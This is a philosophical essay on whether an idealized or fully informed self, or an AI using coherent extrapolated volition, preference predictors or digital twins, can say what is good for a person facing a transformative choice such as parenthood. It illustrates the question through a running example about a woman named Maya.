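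Campbell's model deals fairly well with faulty memory, but only because he has changed the question. His judge rates how satisfying each life feels from the inside, whereas Railton's A+ says which life it would want A to want. Campbell notes that someone's most satisfying life might be a serial killer's, which most people would hopefully not want for themselves even when idealized. His judges agree because they rate the lives without using their own priorities. But Maya was supposed to accept the ranking because of her own priorities. If she cares more about independence than satisfaction, she can't learn from Campbell's scores which life to want.

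### Whether the idealized self still speaks for the person

Even if an idealized Maya could gain all the knowledge she needs, Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the real Maya would have any reason to obey her. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that, for Rosati, a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and understanding every option may take emotional capacities the person lacks. For example, if someone freely points out her friends' faults, her idealized self needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. If the actual person has no empathy, her idealized self's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

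Rosati also argues that the idea of such an advisor is incoherent. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing peach ice cream over liquorice leaves a person's tastes unchanged. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer one. Sobel, whom Murphy (1999) quotes, similarly argues that the limitations that full information removes play a fundamental role in shaping people's capacity to value things as they do.

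Norlin replies that Rosati never shows such an advisor to be impossible, only that imagining one leads to vexing problems. This seems right, and Maya's two lives are much less opposed than the ones Rosati describes. Many parents remember well why they once loved travelling alone. But even a coherent advisor could have changed so much that its preferences meant nothing to Maya, so Rosati's doubt about the advisor's authority is more serious than her doubt about whether one is possible.

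There may also be more than one fully informed Maya. In a passage that Campbell quotes, Velleman observes that nobody could know everything without significant changes to their psychology, and that many different changes might make this possible. One Maya might absorb all the facts by becoming more detached, and another by becoming more sensitive. If they ranked the lives differently, there would be no single answer to what Maya would want if she knew everything.

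Loeb's doubts are more practical. Gwern reports that Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but stresses that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that further information might keep changing the verdict. Loeb also thinks a theory can't limit the information to the science of the person's own time, because what was good for them would then depend implausibly on when they lived. Campbell mentions Loeb's further worry that going over the same facts many times can leave someone bored, bitter or indifferent.

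Gwern answers that these are human limitations, which a sufficiently powerful agent need not share, because the laws of human psychology are only one possibility among many that physics allows. That may be true, but it doesn't help much with Rosati's worry. A being with a very different psychology could absorb every fact about both lives without boredom, but Maya could reasonably ask why its preferences should count as hers.

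Finally, full information doesn't determine whose motives to start with. Sobel calls this the problem of "too many voices". Campbell asks whether a theory should idealize Susan at 5, at 20 or at her present age of 50. Waiting until she has a lifetime's experience would mean considering all the people she might be by then. In Maya's case, idealized versions of her present and later selves might know the same facts and still disagree. Choosing either as the standard looks arbitrary, and combining their views requires some way to compare the strength of one self's preferences with the other's.

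### Asking less of the idealized self

One response is to require less knowledge of the idealized self. Norlin suggests that an informed self might know everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. He thinks Rosati might accept such an account, since she refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This would keep the advisor recognizable as Maya. But on Paul's view, Maya can't know what parenthood is like while she is childless, so her advisor wouldn't know either. The advisor would correct her mistake about the inherited illness and then judge parenthood much as she does now.

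Another response is to stop requiring a perfect judge. As Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument, its first premise is that the judge must never make a mistake. Gwern thinks no moral system could meet that standard, and that without the premise it no longer matters if the idealized self sometimes contradicts itself or lacks some information. A commenter on Gwern's post, torekp, adds that a theory of well-being doesn't need to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't need to classify every head. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some the other, the two lives may be incomparable. This is a sensible way to save the theory, but it would disappoint Maya, because we should expect her informed selves to disagree.

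Railton's formula also offers an answer to Rosati's chocolate example, because the advisor doesn't have to share the tastes of the person being advised. An advisor who loves chocolate can know that the person hates it and want them to order something else. Sobel adds that people already accept advice about desires they don't have yet. For example, a visitor asks locals which restaurants are good, and a parent tells a child to try something because the child might like it.

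But in those cases the food suits tastes the person already has, whereas parenthood may suit Maya only after it has changed her. Shemmer (2011) argues for a further limit in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. A fully informed self, he says, can't want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for them, and there must be some particular way for them to acquire the desire rationally. So the desires it could reasonably want them to have depend on what it could reliably convey to them. If only parents can appreciate the best reason to have a child, Maya's idealized self may be unable to convey that reason to her. Even if it had overcome Sobel's doubts about reports, it would still have to give the real Maya its reasons in a report.

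Rosati objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, so they can't properly address what kind of person to be. Her ideals may conflict with those motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu tries to answer this objection by arguing that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Maya's ideal is to become less guarded with other people, her idealized self starts from that ideal and can favour parenthood on that basis, even though Maya doesn't want a child.

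This is an improvement, because the idealized self can then recommend changes that the actual person would recognize as her own aim, but it doesn't cover changes that none of her ideals supports. Beaulieu also argues that full information would change someone's motives for the better, which is easy to believe in the case of the glass of poison. When the information includes what it is like to love one's own child, the mother and the traveller may disagree about whether the change is a benefit, and settling this by asking someone who has already changed would be circular.

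### When a machine does the comparing

An AI might do better than a hypothetical woman with two lifetimes of memories. crazy88 and the co-author discuss this under the name Personal CEV, which means applying coherent extrapolated volition to one individual. They point out that an ideal advisor theory tries to define what is good for someone, so it needs a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case. Personal CEV can tolerate some error because it is only a technique for helping an AI find out what is of value to the person.

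The paper tests Sobel's objections on a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and trade votes. The parliament doesn't need amnesia, because no member lives more than one life, and it has a procedure for combining their voices. The paper concludes that this model avoids three of Sobel's four objections: the two about amnesia and the one about too many voices.

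They are clearly right about amnesia. An AI can start each simulation from the same state, so it has no reason to make anyone forget anything. Boredom and the length of a human lifetime also no longer matter, because these objections depended on fitting several lives into one human mind.

The reply to the "too many voices" objection is less convincing. The paper admits that no member of the parliament can compare its own life with all the others. Suppose Maya's parliament has 100 members, and 90 per cent of the parents and 90 per cent of the childless members prefer the kind of life they have had. If there are 50 of each, the vote is tied. If 70 are parents, the parliament votes 66 to 34 for having a child. If only 30 are parents, it votes against by the same margin.

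Whoever appoints the members therefore largely decides the result. Appointing them according to how likely each life is wouldn't help, because that depends on the decision Maya is trying to make. Trading might help a little, since the members could agree on one child and a few years abroad. But they can't compromise on whether to have a child at all, and deciding whether one side should prevail because its wishes are stronger again requires comparing different selves. The paper raises a different concern about appointments. If most of the person's possible lives would drive them insane, a random selection could lead to "a vote by the mad".

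The problem also arises today for AI advisors that adapt to individual users. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, imagines an advisor that builds a digital twin of the user as they are and a second model of the person they aspire to be. The advisor must either preserve the values the user started with or follow the user's changing aspirations. Lang recommends that it reason through apparent changes with the user, and accept a radical change only if there is a radical justification, such as a transformative experience. This seems a good rule for someone who has already changed. But Maya hasn't had the experience yet, and she doesn't aspire to be the later self in the forecast, so the rule gives her no reason to adopt that self's values now.

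Sobel's fourth objection is that an idealized self that has known a perfect existence might think its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. People left with severe mental damage after an accident can have a similar bias about their own lives, because they compare them with life before. The paper suggests that this objection may still apply to the parliament. It seems unlikely to matter for Maya if the parliament's members have led ordinary lives as parents or travellers, but it could matter if the AI also included greatly improved versions of her.

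Prediction by machine raises a further difficulty. A simulation accurate enough to show how Maya would respond to twenty years of parenthood might itself be a being with moral standing. If so, the AI would be creating people, some of whom might be miserable, to advise Maya about whether to have a child. A rougher model would avoid this problem but be less accurate.

The AI might not have to simulate whole lives. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky describes starting with a model that predicts a person's decisions. If someone mistakes a glass of bleach for water and wants to drink it, an accurate model will predict that they drink it. But if the AI can separate what the person ultimately values from what they believe, it can replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. In the revised model, the person refuses the bleach and asks for water. Yudkowsky expects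 the separation to be hard, because an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy.

This approach answers much of Sobel's complaint about reports, because the AI only has to predict Maya's response to motherhood, not appreciate what it is like. But the bleach example is simple because the person's values stay the same. The AI could give the modelled Maya the accurate belief that she would come to love family life, and she might still refuse, because by her present values that isn't a reason to have a child. Alternatively, the AI could let the modelled Maya go through parenthood and then ask her whether to have a child. She might well say yes, but the AI would have changed the values it was supposed to hold fixed.

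## How coherent extrapolated volition treats personal growth

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) meant the AI to let some of a person's values change. Some clauses in his proposal correct people's beliefs, while others let them grow into different people. He wanted to allow this growth because people's moral views have improved a great deal and may improve further. A practice that is normal today might horrify people later, as segregated buses do now, and an AI that served only present values couldn't identify it.

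CEV is a proposal for humanity as a whole, so an AI following it wouldn't tell Maya whether to have a child. Yudkowsky hoped that it would settle on a small set of background rules and not manage individual lives. But in principle the AI works out what each person would want before it looks for agreement, so the clauses about growth would apply to Maya.

### What each clause does

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The clause "knew more" covers cases like this, where Fred would learn a fact but still want the diamond. Correcting Maya's mistake about the inherited illness would be similar, although Sobel's and Rosati's objections suggest that learning what parenthood is like might change her values.

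The "thought faster" clause gives a person more time to think but no new facts. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see an easier way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear, but they would still want the banana. However, Yudkowsky extends the clause to cover thinking with more neurons, and Maya might not keep all her old tastes if she had many more neurons.

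Under the clause "were more the people we wished we were", the AI does change the person, but only in a direction they already want to go. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to stop Steve from hurting others. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he thinks nobody should kill out of hatred, and that he hopes to become someone who hates no one. It predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the killing isn't part of Fred's volition. The clause doesn't let the AI consult a Maya who puts family life first, because the real Maya has no wish to become that person.

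The condition "had grown up farther together" goes further. Yudkowsky wants the AI to predict how people would develop in each other's company, not how a person would turn out after making every decision alone in a padded cell. In reply to a reader's question, he describes the ideal procedure that the AI would approximate: give the person new knowledge, have them think for a year, and see what their opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. Over that time, the person would acquire new values as well as information.

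Maya's case has a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. To simulate those fifty years, the AI has to assume either that she has a child or that she never does, but whether to have one is the question the grown-up Maya was supposed to answer. The AI could simulate both lives, but it would then have two grown-up Mayas, whose answers might differ.

The remaining clauses govern what the AI does with its results. It acts where people's extrapolated wishes converge and cohere. Where their future depends on a decision they haven't made, it leaves the options open and waits. A strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent, so coherence isn't a majority vote. The AI also has to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated", so it works out which of Fred's desires he wants it to count before it works out what he would want. The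 procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Yudkowsky's wiki page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, gives a shorter list. People would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as the AI, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly, and be better at controlling or modifying themselves. This list replaces growing up with the ability to change oneself. People's existing wishes would then determine how they change, which makes those wishes even more important.

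*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to CEV's assumption that an idealized state reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now. This objection seems wrong in the diamond example, because Fred's choice clearly reflects his values better once he knows where the diamond is, but it is much stronger when the idealization involves fifty years of personal growth.

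### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, which he admits are ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can give only a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana once you had it but would complain if you didn't get it. Distance depends on how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your current self, and on how firm the steps leading to it were.

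Maya's extrapolated wish about children has a lot of spread if it depends on which life she leads. It isn't muddled, and may be the opposite, since a muddled person is dissatisfied either way and Maya might be happy with her life whether or not she had a child. Yudkowsky has no name for this. It's better for her than muddle, but it doesn't make her choice any easier for an AI to predict.

Distance comes in three grades. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish if someone explained it. At medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to them only after a long education and a lot of argument. At long distance, they would not understand it at all.

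The wish that Maya would have after hearing her test result is at short distance. Her later self's wish for family life is harder to place. Medium distance seems closest, because Maya understands the wish at once when the AI describes it, but may believe the forecast and still not want a child. But if Paul is right, no amount of education and argument would have the same effect on her as having the child.

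The measure works poorly here because explaining a wish to someone can mean getting them to understand it or getting them to share it. Fred understands and shares the wish as soon as he hears where the diamond is. Maya can understand in a minute that she would put her child first, but she may need a transformative experience to share that priority. If her later reasons include what it is like to love that particular child, she couldn't understand that part of the explanation beforehand.

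However, Yudkowsky suspects that people would put Fred's rejection of the killing at short distance, rather than the medium distance he gives it, if self-modification were a routine part of life. This reasoning wrongly implies that Maya's later approval of parenthood is at short distance, much like Fred's choice of box B, because having a child is one of the most routine forms of self-modification. A familiar change is easier to predict, but Maya's change, unlike Fred's, wouldn't satisfy a wish she already had.

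### Wishes about growth

CEV appears to protect Maya from this mistake, because the AI should extrapolate her values in the way she wants. If she doesn't want it to count the changes that parenthood would make in her, it ignores what she would say as a mother and concludes that she would stay childless.

But Maya formed this wish about her own growth without knowing what parenthood is like. If Paul is right that she can't tell what the experience would be worth to her, she also can't tell what she is excluding. CEV is supposed to look past uninformed wishes like this one. To inform the wish, the AI would have to consult a version of Maya who had been a parent, and who would probably want the change to count. But the real Maya has asked the AI not to consult that version. The AI must therefore either rely on an uninformed wish or stop extrapolating Maya as she wishes. She would be no better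 informed if she had told the AI to count every change that parenthood made.

So Paul's problem also applies to the extrapolated person, because Maya can't judge in advance either the life or whether to trust the person it would make of her. This argument is an inference from Paul's premise and Yudkowsky's clause. Yudkowsky comes close to it when a reader suggests that the best wishes may belong to a wise few. He replies that the AI can learn what counts as wiser only from people's own judgment of wisdom. It can't use the definition they would give if they were already wiser by that definition, but it can work out how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. It can then repeat the step with the improved person, keeping track of the growing distance. The extrapolation has to start from the current self, with no "skyhook" to lift it from above.

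This avoids the circle by accepting Maya's present wishes about growth as a starting point, whether or not they are informed. Often that does little harm, because later rounds correct early mistakes. If she wrongly thought statistics were useless, a slightly better-informed Maya would soon ask to learn some. But her wish to exclude parenthood perpetuates itself, because every later Maya is also childless and lacks the experience that might make her drop it. The rounds reach a stable answer, but rounds that included parenthood from the start might reach an equally stable answer in favour of having a child.

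Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different self-consistent endpoints, and he doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. This attitude is reasonable for a civilization with several good futures open to it, but it doesn't help a person choose between two lives.

The order of Maya's experiences can also matter, even if she approves of all of them. Suppose the extrapolated Maya will spend a summer looking after her baby nephew and a year working alone in Nairobi, and the real Maya would gladly do both. Her priorities start at −1 on a made-up scale, where positive numbers favour family and negative numbers favour independence. The first experience moves her 6 points, toward family if it is the summer or toward independence if it is the year. The second moves her only 3 points the other way, because she sees it through values that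 the first has shaped. She therefore ends at 2 if the summer comes first and at −4 if the year does.

If the summer comes first, she ends at −1 + 6 − 3 = 2, having missed her nephew all year. If Nairobi comes first, she ends at −1 − 6 + 3 = −4, having found the summer confining. Maya does the same things in both cases, but their order changes her view about having a child.

Yudkowsky would presumably record the difference as spread, but spread depends on probabilities, and the two orders have no natural probabilities when the AI chooses between them. A commenter called seed raises this worry below *Mahatma Armstrong*, a 2013 post by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. No brain can hold all the knowledge in the universe, so the AI must choose what to tell a person and in what order. Someone might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, and less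 after hearing a hundred stories of people behaving badly.

### Armstrong's seven steps

The post describes how an extrapolation could go wrong even though each self approves the next step. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2 is perfectly altruistic toward humans and cares more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should come first, so he extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. Because sentience is hard to define, Armstrong 4 includes all living things. Viruses blur the boundary of life, so Armstrong 5 decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 finds some beauty in everything, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, so he resolves to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

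Armstrong claims only that such drift is possible, but he rejects the values it would lead to. To the objection that he would reach these values by a path he wants to follow, he replies that now he knows where the path goes, he wants a different one. He also gives Armstrong 7 no credit for having started out as him, since torture could probably make him accept any values.

Several readers thought the steps were bad. moridinamael noted that deciding to value all worthwhile things is circular, and expected a more intelligent Armstrong to notice. Lukas Gloor compared Armstrong 1 to an 18th-century white man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women might come next. Gloor argued that if each step is sound, Armstrong 1 isn't entitled to reject the conclusion before going through the reasoning. This is a fair criticism, because a horrifying conclusion doesn't by itself prove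 that a step was wrong.

But someone still has to distinguish sound steps from unsound ones. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky imagines showing the story to a young AI as an example of how CEV shouldn't work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. Another reader, cousin_it, continues the scene. The human isn't smart enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

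This joke has the same structure as Maya's problem, with intelligence in place of experience. Nancy Lebovitz, also commenting on Armstrong's post, says that people base many of their values on experience, and that there is a limit to how far anyone can extrapolate experiences they haven't had. She is talking about values in general and doesn't mention wishes about how to grow.

Maya's case is harder than Armstrong's in one respect, because it contains no silly step. A single common experience takes her from one set of values to the other, and she may end up a contented mother, which few people would regard as a sign that something had gone wrong.

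### Limits on the extrapolation

One proposed repair is to have the earlier self approve each stage. In moridinamael's version, Armstrong 2 argues for his new values, and the extrapolation continues only if Armstrong 1 accepts them. Armstrong 1 has to keep this veto throughout, because if each self only had to satisfy the one before, the extrapolation could still reach Armstrong 7.

Another commenter on Armstrong's post, nigerweiss, describes a strict version. The AI treats any change in the person's values as an action, predicts everything that would follow from it, including later changes, and refuses to make it if the person would now object to the result. That rules out Armstrong 7, but nigerweiss points out that it also stops a committed racist from ever outgrowing racism. Yudkowsky similarly worries about letting people in the past veto the future. He thinks most American abolitionists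 of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have questioned abolition if it led there. He considers appointing a broad-minded "Last Judge" who could only approve or reject the AI's predicted outcome, but such a judge could make the same kind of mistake.

Under a strict veto, Maya gets the answer she would have given without extrapolation. Letting her later self argue with her might help a little, but the AI would need to know which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation. And if Maya remained unconvinced, the AI couldn't tell whether she had understood and rejected her later self's reasons or had never understood them.

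*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses nearly the opposite test as one constraint on AI systems that affect people's preferences. A course of events passes if the person, with the preferences they have at the end, would not prefer any readily available revision of what happened. Maya might pass this test both as a parent and as a childless traveller. The result also depends on which point counts as the end, as *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges. A parent might give one answer after three months of broken sleep and another after ten years.

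A second repair is to stop the extrapolation after a set number of steps. As a compromise, nigerweiss would allow only two or three at first, and let the resulting self raise or lower the number. In Armstrong's story, three steps lead to someone who cares equally about all sentient creatures, which many people could accept. But steps have no natural size, so someone else could tell the same story in thirty. A limit on steps doesn't help with Maya, because a single step changes her.

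Yudkowsky suggests a subtler limit. As our predicted future selves become more distant from us, "do this" should lose force much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now comprehend. That wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Later in the same text, he treats this rule as a feature of a good world to live in and leaves open whether it belongs in the AI's starting procedure.

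Under this rule, an AI advising Maya wouldn't use her later self's approval as a reason to urge her to have a child, but it might warn her before she did something that made having one impossible. This seems about right as advice, but it is less secure as a principle, because her later self's opinion could be phrased as either an instruction to have a child or a warning against remaining childless. Yudkowsky would distinguish the two by asking how narrow a range of futures the AI is steering toward or away from, but neither parenthood nor childlessness is narrow.

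The third repair is to act only where many growth paths agree. TsviBT, in another comment on Armstrong's post, would keep only what a person wants under almost any reasonable extrapolation, such as an end to involuntary death. Yudkowsky proposes something similar for humanity. The AI could extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without running into long-distance vetoes. If that failed, it could try one other order of evaluation. If that failed too, it should stop, because humanity apparently doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

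But agreement between paths isn't always good evidence about the person. Armstrong points out that if a vast number of starting points lead to a few endpoints, the result depends more on the process than on the initial values. A reader, gjm, sees no flaw in this, since there may be few satisfactory endpoints. But almost every path that included a year of daily heroin would lead to the same view of heroin. Similarly, if most paths through parenthood lead Maya to put family first, this may mainly reflect what parenthood does to people. Agreement is much more informative when it holds between versions of Maya who have had the experience and versions who haven't.

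The two groups would probably agree about a lot. For instance, neither would want Maya to base her decision on a false belief about an inherited illness, or want the AI to lie to her. *Position* (2026) recommends starting from such requirements (accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules) because almost any set of goals needs them. It criticizes CEV as "volitional all the way down", since even honesty would depend on what idealized people turned out to want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

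Requiring agreement is the most defensible of these repairs, but it gives the AI no answer about whether Maya should have a child, because the two groups disagree about that. Following Yudkowsky's rule for decisions that people haven't yet made, the AI would leave her options open and wait, but it can't wait indefinitely because Maya is in her early thirties.

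## How an AI could forecast values a person does not yet have

Maya has to decide within a few years, and a forecast might help her even if her idealized selves never agree. Forecasting also requires less of the AI than CEV does, because the AI only has to predict what Maya would value after some years of parenthood and can leave open how much that should count. But evidence for this prediction is hard to find because Maya has no children, so her writing, purchases and choices don't contain the values she would have as a parent. The AI has to look for evidence in people who have become parents, in Maya's responses to experiences that resemble parenthood, or in a simulation of her as a parent.

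### Reports from similar people

The simplest method is to find parents who used to resemble Maya, ask what they value now, and predict that she would come to value the same things. In 2014 the medical ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a similar method, the Patient Preference Predictor, to help families choose treatment for someone who can no longer decide. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion, attitudes and past experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then use the links between these characteristics and preferences to estimate what the patient would want.

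For the AI to forecast Maya's values, researchers would need to question people before they had children and again years later. Otherwise the AI would have to rely on parents' memories of what they used to care about.

The method can fail because "similar" has no fixed meaning. Suppose that of 1,000 mothers who had their first child at Maya's age, 80 per cent now put family first. Among the 100 of them who had said beforehand that they didn't want children, 55 per cent put family first. Only 8 of those 100 had also planned years of work abroad, and 3 of the 8 put family first. The AI could defend a forecast of 80, 55 or 38 per cent. The last group is the most like Maya, but it is so small that if one more of the 8 had put family first, the figure would have been 50 per cent.

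Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, sees a further problem with what the parents would report. Maya couldn't use their utilities unless someone could match her scale to theirs. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but the steps between them may be unequal, people may understand the words differently, and liking an outcome is only part of valuing it. The AI also can't replace ratings with data on who chose to have children. A streaming service can learn what people like from what they watch, but if people choose parenthood without knowing what it will be worth to them, the choice reveals little about its value. These problems seem manageable for a forecast of Maya's priorities, because researchers could ask parents about specific trade-offs, such as whether they would now accept a year's posting away from their children.

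### Adding the person's own data

Rid and Wendler's predictor would give the same answer for any two patients with the same survey profile. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personalized version, the P4, to address this. It describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. The survey-based predictor might indicate that most young women with her background wouldn't want it, while the P4 might predict from S's own writing that she probably would.

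To build a P4, developers would take a language model already trained on a vast amount of general text and train it further on text by or about S. This step, called fine-tuning, could use her health records, questionnaires, emails, blog posts and social media, and perhaps her shopping history. Developers could give the health records more influence by training on them more times. The family could then ask the model which treatment S would want, how strongly, and how much say she would want them to have. As of April 2026, the P4's designers hadn't completed a detailed prototype, but *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have built a similar preliminary system.

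The P4 has an easier task than Maya's AI, because S had formed her values before her injury. A model fine-tuned on Maya's emails would presumably answer as Maya would today, saying that she wants to stay childless. To forecast her later values, the AI would instead have to use her data to work out which parents she resembles. Villiger suggests that it might count the baby videos she watches, or the photographs she takes of her friends' babies. But the AI can't predict anything from these facts without a rule, such as "the more baby videos people watch, the more they will value parenthood", which it has to learn from other people. If Maya only watches the videos because her sister keeps sending them, the rule will mislead the AI about her. Her messages to her sister might reveal the mistake, but the AI would need another rule to interpret them.

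### Inferring a new value from familiar ones

An AI could rely more on Maya's own responses if it treated parenthood as partly like things she has already done. Bykvist similarly suggested that she could extrapolate from lack of sleep and strong attachment. A hierarchical Bayesian model quantifies this reasoning. It sorts experiences into groups within larger groups and predicts a new one from the narrowest group it seems to fit. Someone who has enjoyed three crime novels by one author can expect to enjoy a fourth. If the author is new to them, they can predict from how much they have liked crime novels in general, but with less confidence. The model can also allow for the possibility that an experience fits no existing group.

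Suppose Maya has rated three experiences of looking after someone on a scale from −10 to 10. She gave 4 to nursing her father after an operation, 6 to keeping a friend's dog, and 5 to training a younger colleague, an average of 5. The AI assigns a probability of 0.3 to parenthood belonging with these experiences and 0.7 to its being a kind of its own. In the second case, it uses the average of all the big experiences in her life, which is 1. Its estimate for parenthood is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, with a wide margin of error. The margin allows for Paul's point that parenthood may be unlike anything Maya knows, but the estimate still gives her some guidance.

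The 0.3 is hard to justify, because keeping a dog resembles raising a daughter in some ways and not in others, and three ratings can't show which ways matter. More seriously, all the ratings come from the present Maya. The calculation assumes that she would judge parenthood by the same standards, so it predicts how much a woman with her current values would like a parent's life. The AI could extend the model by studying how much earlier upheavals, such as leaving home or her first long job abroad, changed her priorities. But she has had few of them, and most of the evidence about how parenthood changes people would again have to come from parents.

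### Putting a digital twin through the experience

A digital twin is a model built from a person's data to answer or choose as that person would. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) gives the instructions for one that predicts how a study participant will rate a new message. The language model receives the participant's details and up to seven earlier messages with their ratings, and must "stay faithful to past ratings". That makes sense for predicting the next rating, but it would prevent a twin of Maya from predicting any change in her views.

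Villiger considers a digital twin of Maya that can change. The twin would choose to have a child and be altered by the simulated experience, and Maya could then talk to what he calls her "digital twin plus parenthood". He thinks an accurate one is far from feasible at the moment, but people can already talk to something that looks similar. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which someone enters two options for a major life decision and talks to a photorealistic, older version of themselves for each. The system adds a third future self, who has taken an alternative based on the person's goals and values. A future self can be convincing without being accurate, and Villiger notes that the developers of Future You, another platform for exploring possible futures, stress that they aren't accurately predicting anyone's future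 self.

The simulation's weak point is its rule for how ten years of raising a child would change Maya's values, because nothing she has written as a childless woman shows what that rule should be. A language model would probably rely on what parents tend to write about parenthood, including in greeting cards and novels. The twin might then come to love family life because parents in such writing usually do.

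In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) discuss a more careful design, the digital life model, for young patients like Hannah, a 12-year-old who refused a heart transplant and insisted she wouldn't change her mind. In the real case behind the example, the girl did change her mind, and at 18 she said she was glad she had. The model would simulate how a person's outlook might develop in different futures, starting from their current values, personality and relationships. Developers would base the simulation on evidence of how similar people expected to respond to comparable events and how they actually responded.

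Comparing people's expectations with their later ratings is an improvement, because errors in the expectations may follow a pattern. If people like Maya expected to rate parenthood at −3 and later rated it at 2, the AI could add 5 points to Maya's expected rating. Wilkinson and colleagues recognize that training a model on expectations alone would be circular, because the model would learn the same errors. But they also admit that it is difficult to decide which people are "similar" and which situations are "comparable", and the most elaborate of the four methods depends on that judgment, as does the simplest.

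### The right experience or the right person

Villiger argues that any such AI forecast faces a dilemma. If the AI learns from parents, the forecast concerns the right experience but uses other people's values. If it learns only from Maya, it uses her own values, but they don't concern parenthood. As an example of the second sort, suppose that the option a person wrote about most warmly always turned out to be worth the most to them. An AI could apply this pattern to a transformative choice and make a truly personal forecast. But Villiger asks why a person's warmth about parenthood should predict anything if nobody can know in advance what parenthood is worth to them. He also asks how a person should decide if the two sorts of forecast disagree.

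All prediction generalizes, however. A doctor who expects a drug to lower Maya's blood pressure has learned this from other patients, but is still predicting Maya's blood pressure. In the same way, the AI would use other people's values as evidence to forecast hers. Earp and colleagues list the similar technical objection that the P4 relies on inferences by analogy and so can never be certain, but this is also true of every weather forecast.

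The second half of the dilemma doesn't look decisive either. Researchers could compare what people wrote before having children with what they say afterward to check whether writing warmly about parenthood predicts valuing it. Villiger's own 2023 proposal already treats a longing for a child as a hint, and warm messages seem to be a similar hint. If the two sorts of forecast disagreed about Maya, the AI could check which had been right more often in earlier cases where they disagreed. Researchers may not have collected enough cases yet, but nothing in principle prevents them from doing so.

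Villiger anticipates the reply that only accuracy matters and grants, for the sake of argument, that the forecast is accurate. He answers that Maya would still be alienated from her later self and wouldn't know how much weight to give that self's preferences. Those problems concern the use of a correct forecast and don't rule out an AI making one, so the dilemma is better understood as an explanation of why accuracy is so hard to achieve.

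### When the record contains no answer

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, criticizes personalized predictors (P4s) on different grounds. A P4 is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on the patient's own values. If the records show what the patient would want, the family could read them, so the P4 is unnecessary. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general text it was first trained on. The P4 is then unhelpful, and also misleading if its answer sounds like the patient.

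Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if life support saved her. In one version, Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such paralysis. A relative reading the message can see that it was recent and came from a long, thoughtful conversation, but fine-tuning removes these details. In a second version, Alice has never written anything relevant, but the P4 still gives an answer. In a third, Alice has belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support from paralysed people. She has recently confided her doubts to a friend, but still repeats the church's view to her family because she fears their judgment. Marchegiani expects the P4 to side with the church, because that view appears most often in the data. She would replace the P4 with a search tool that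 finds Alice's relevant statements on both sides and quotes them with their dates and sources.

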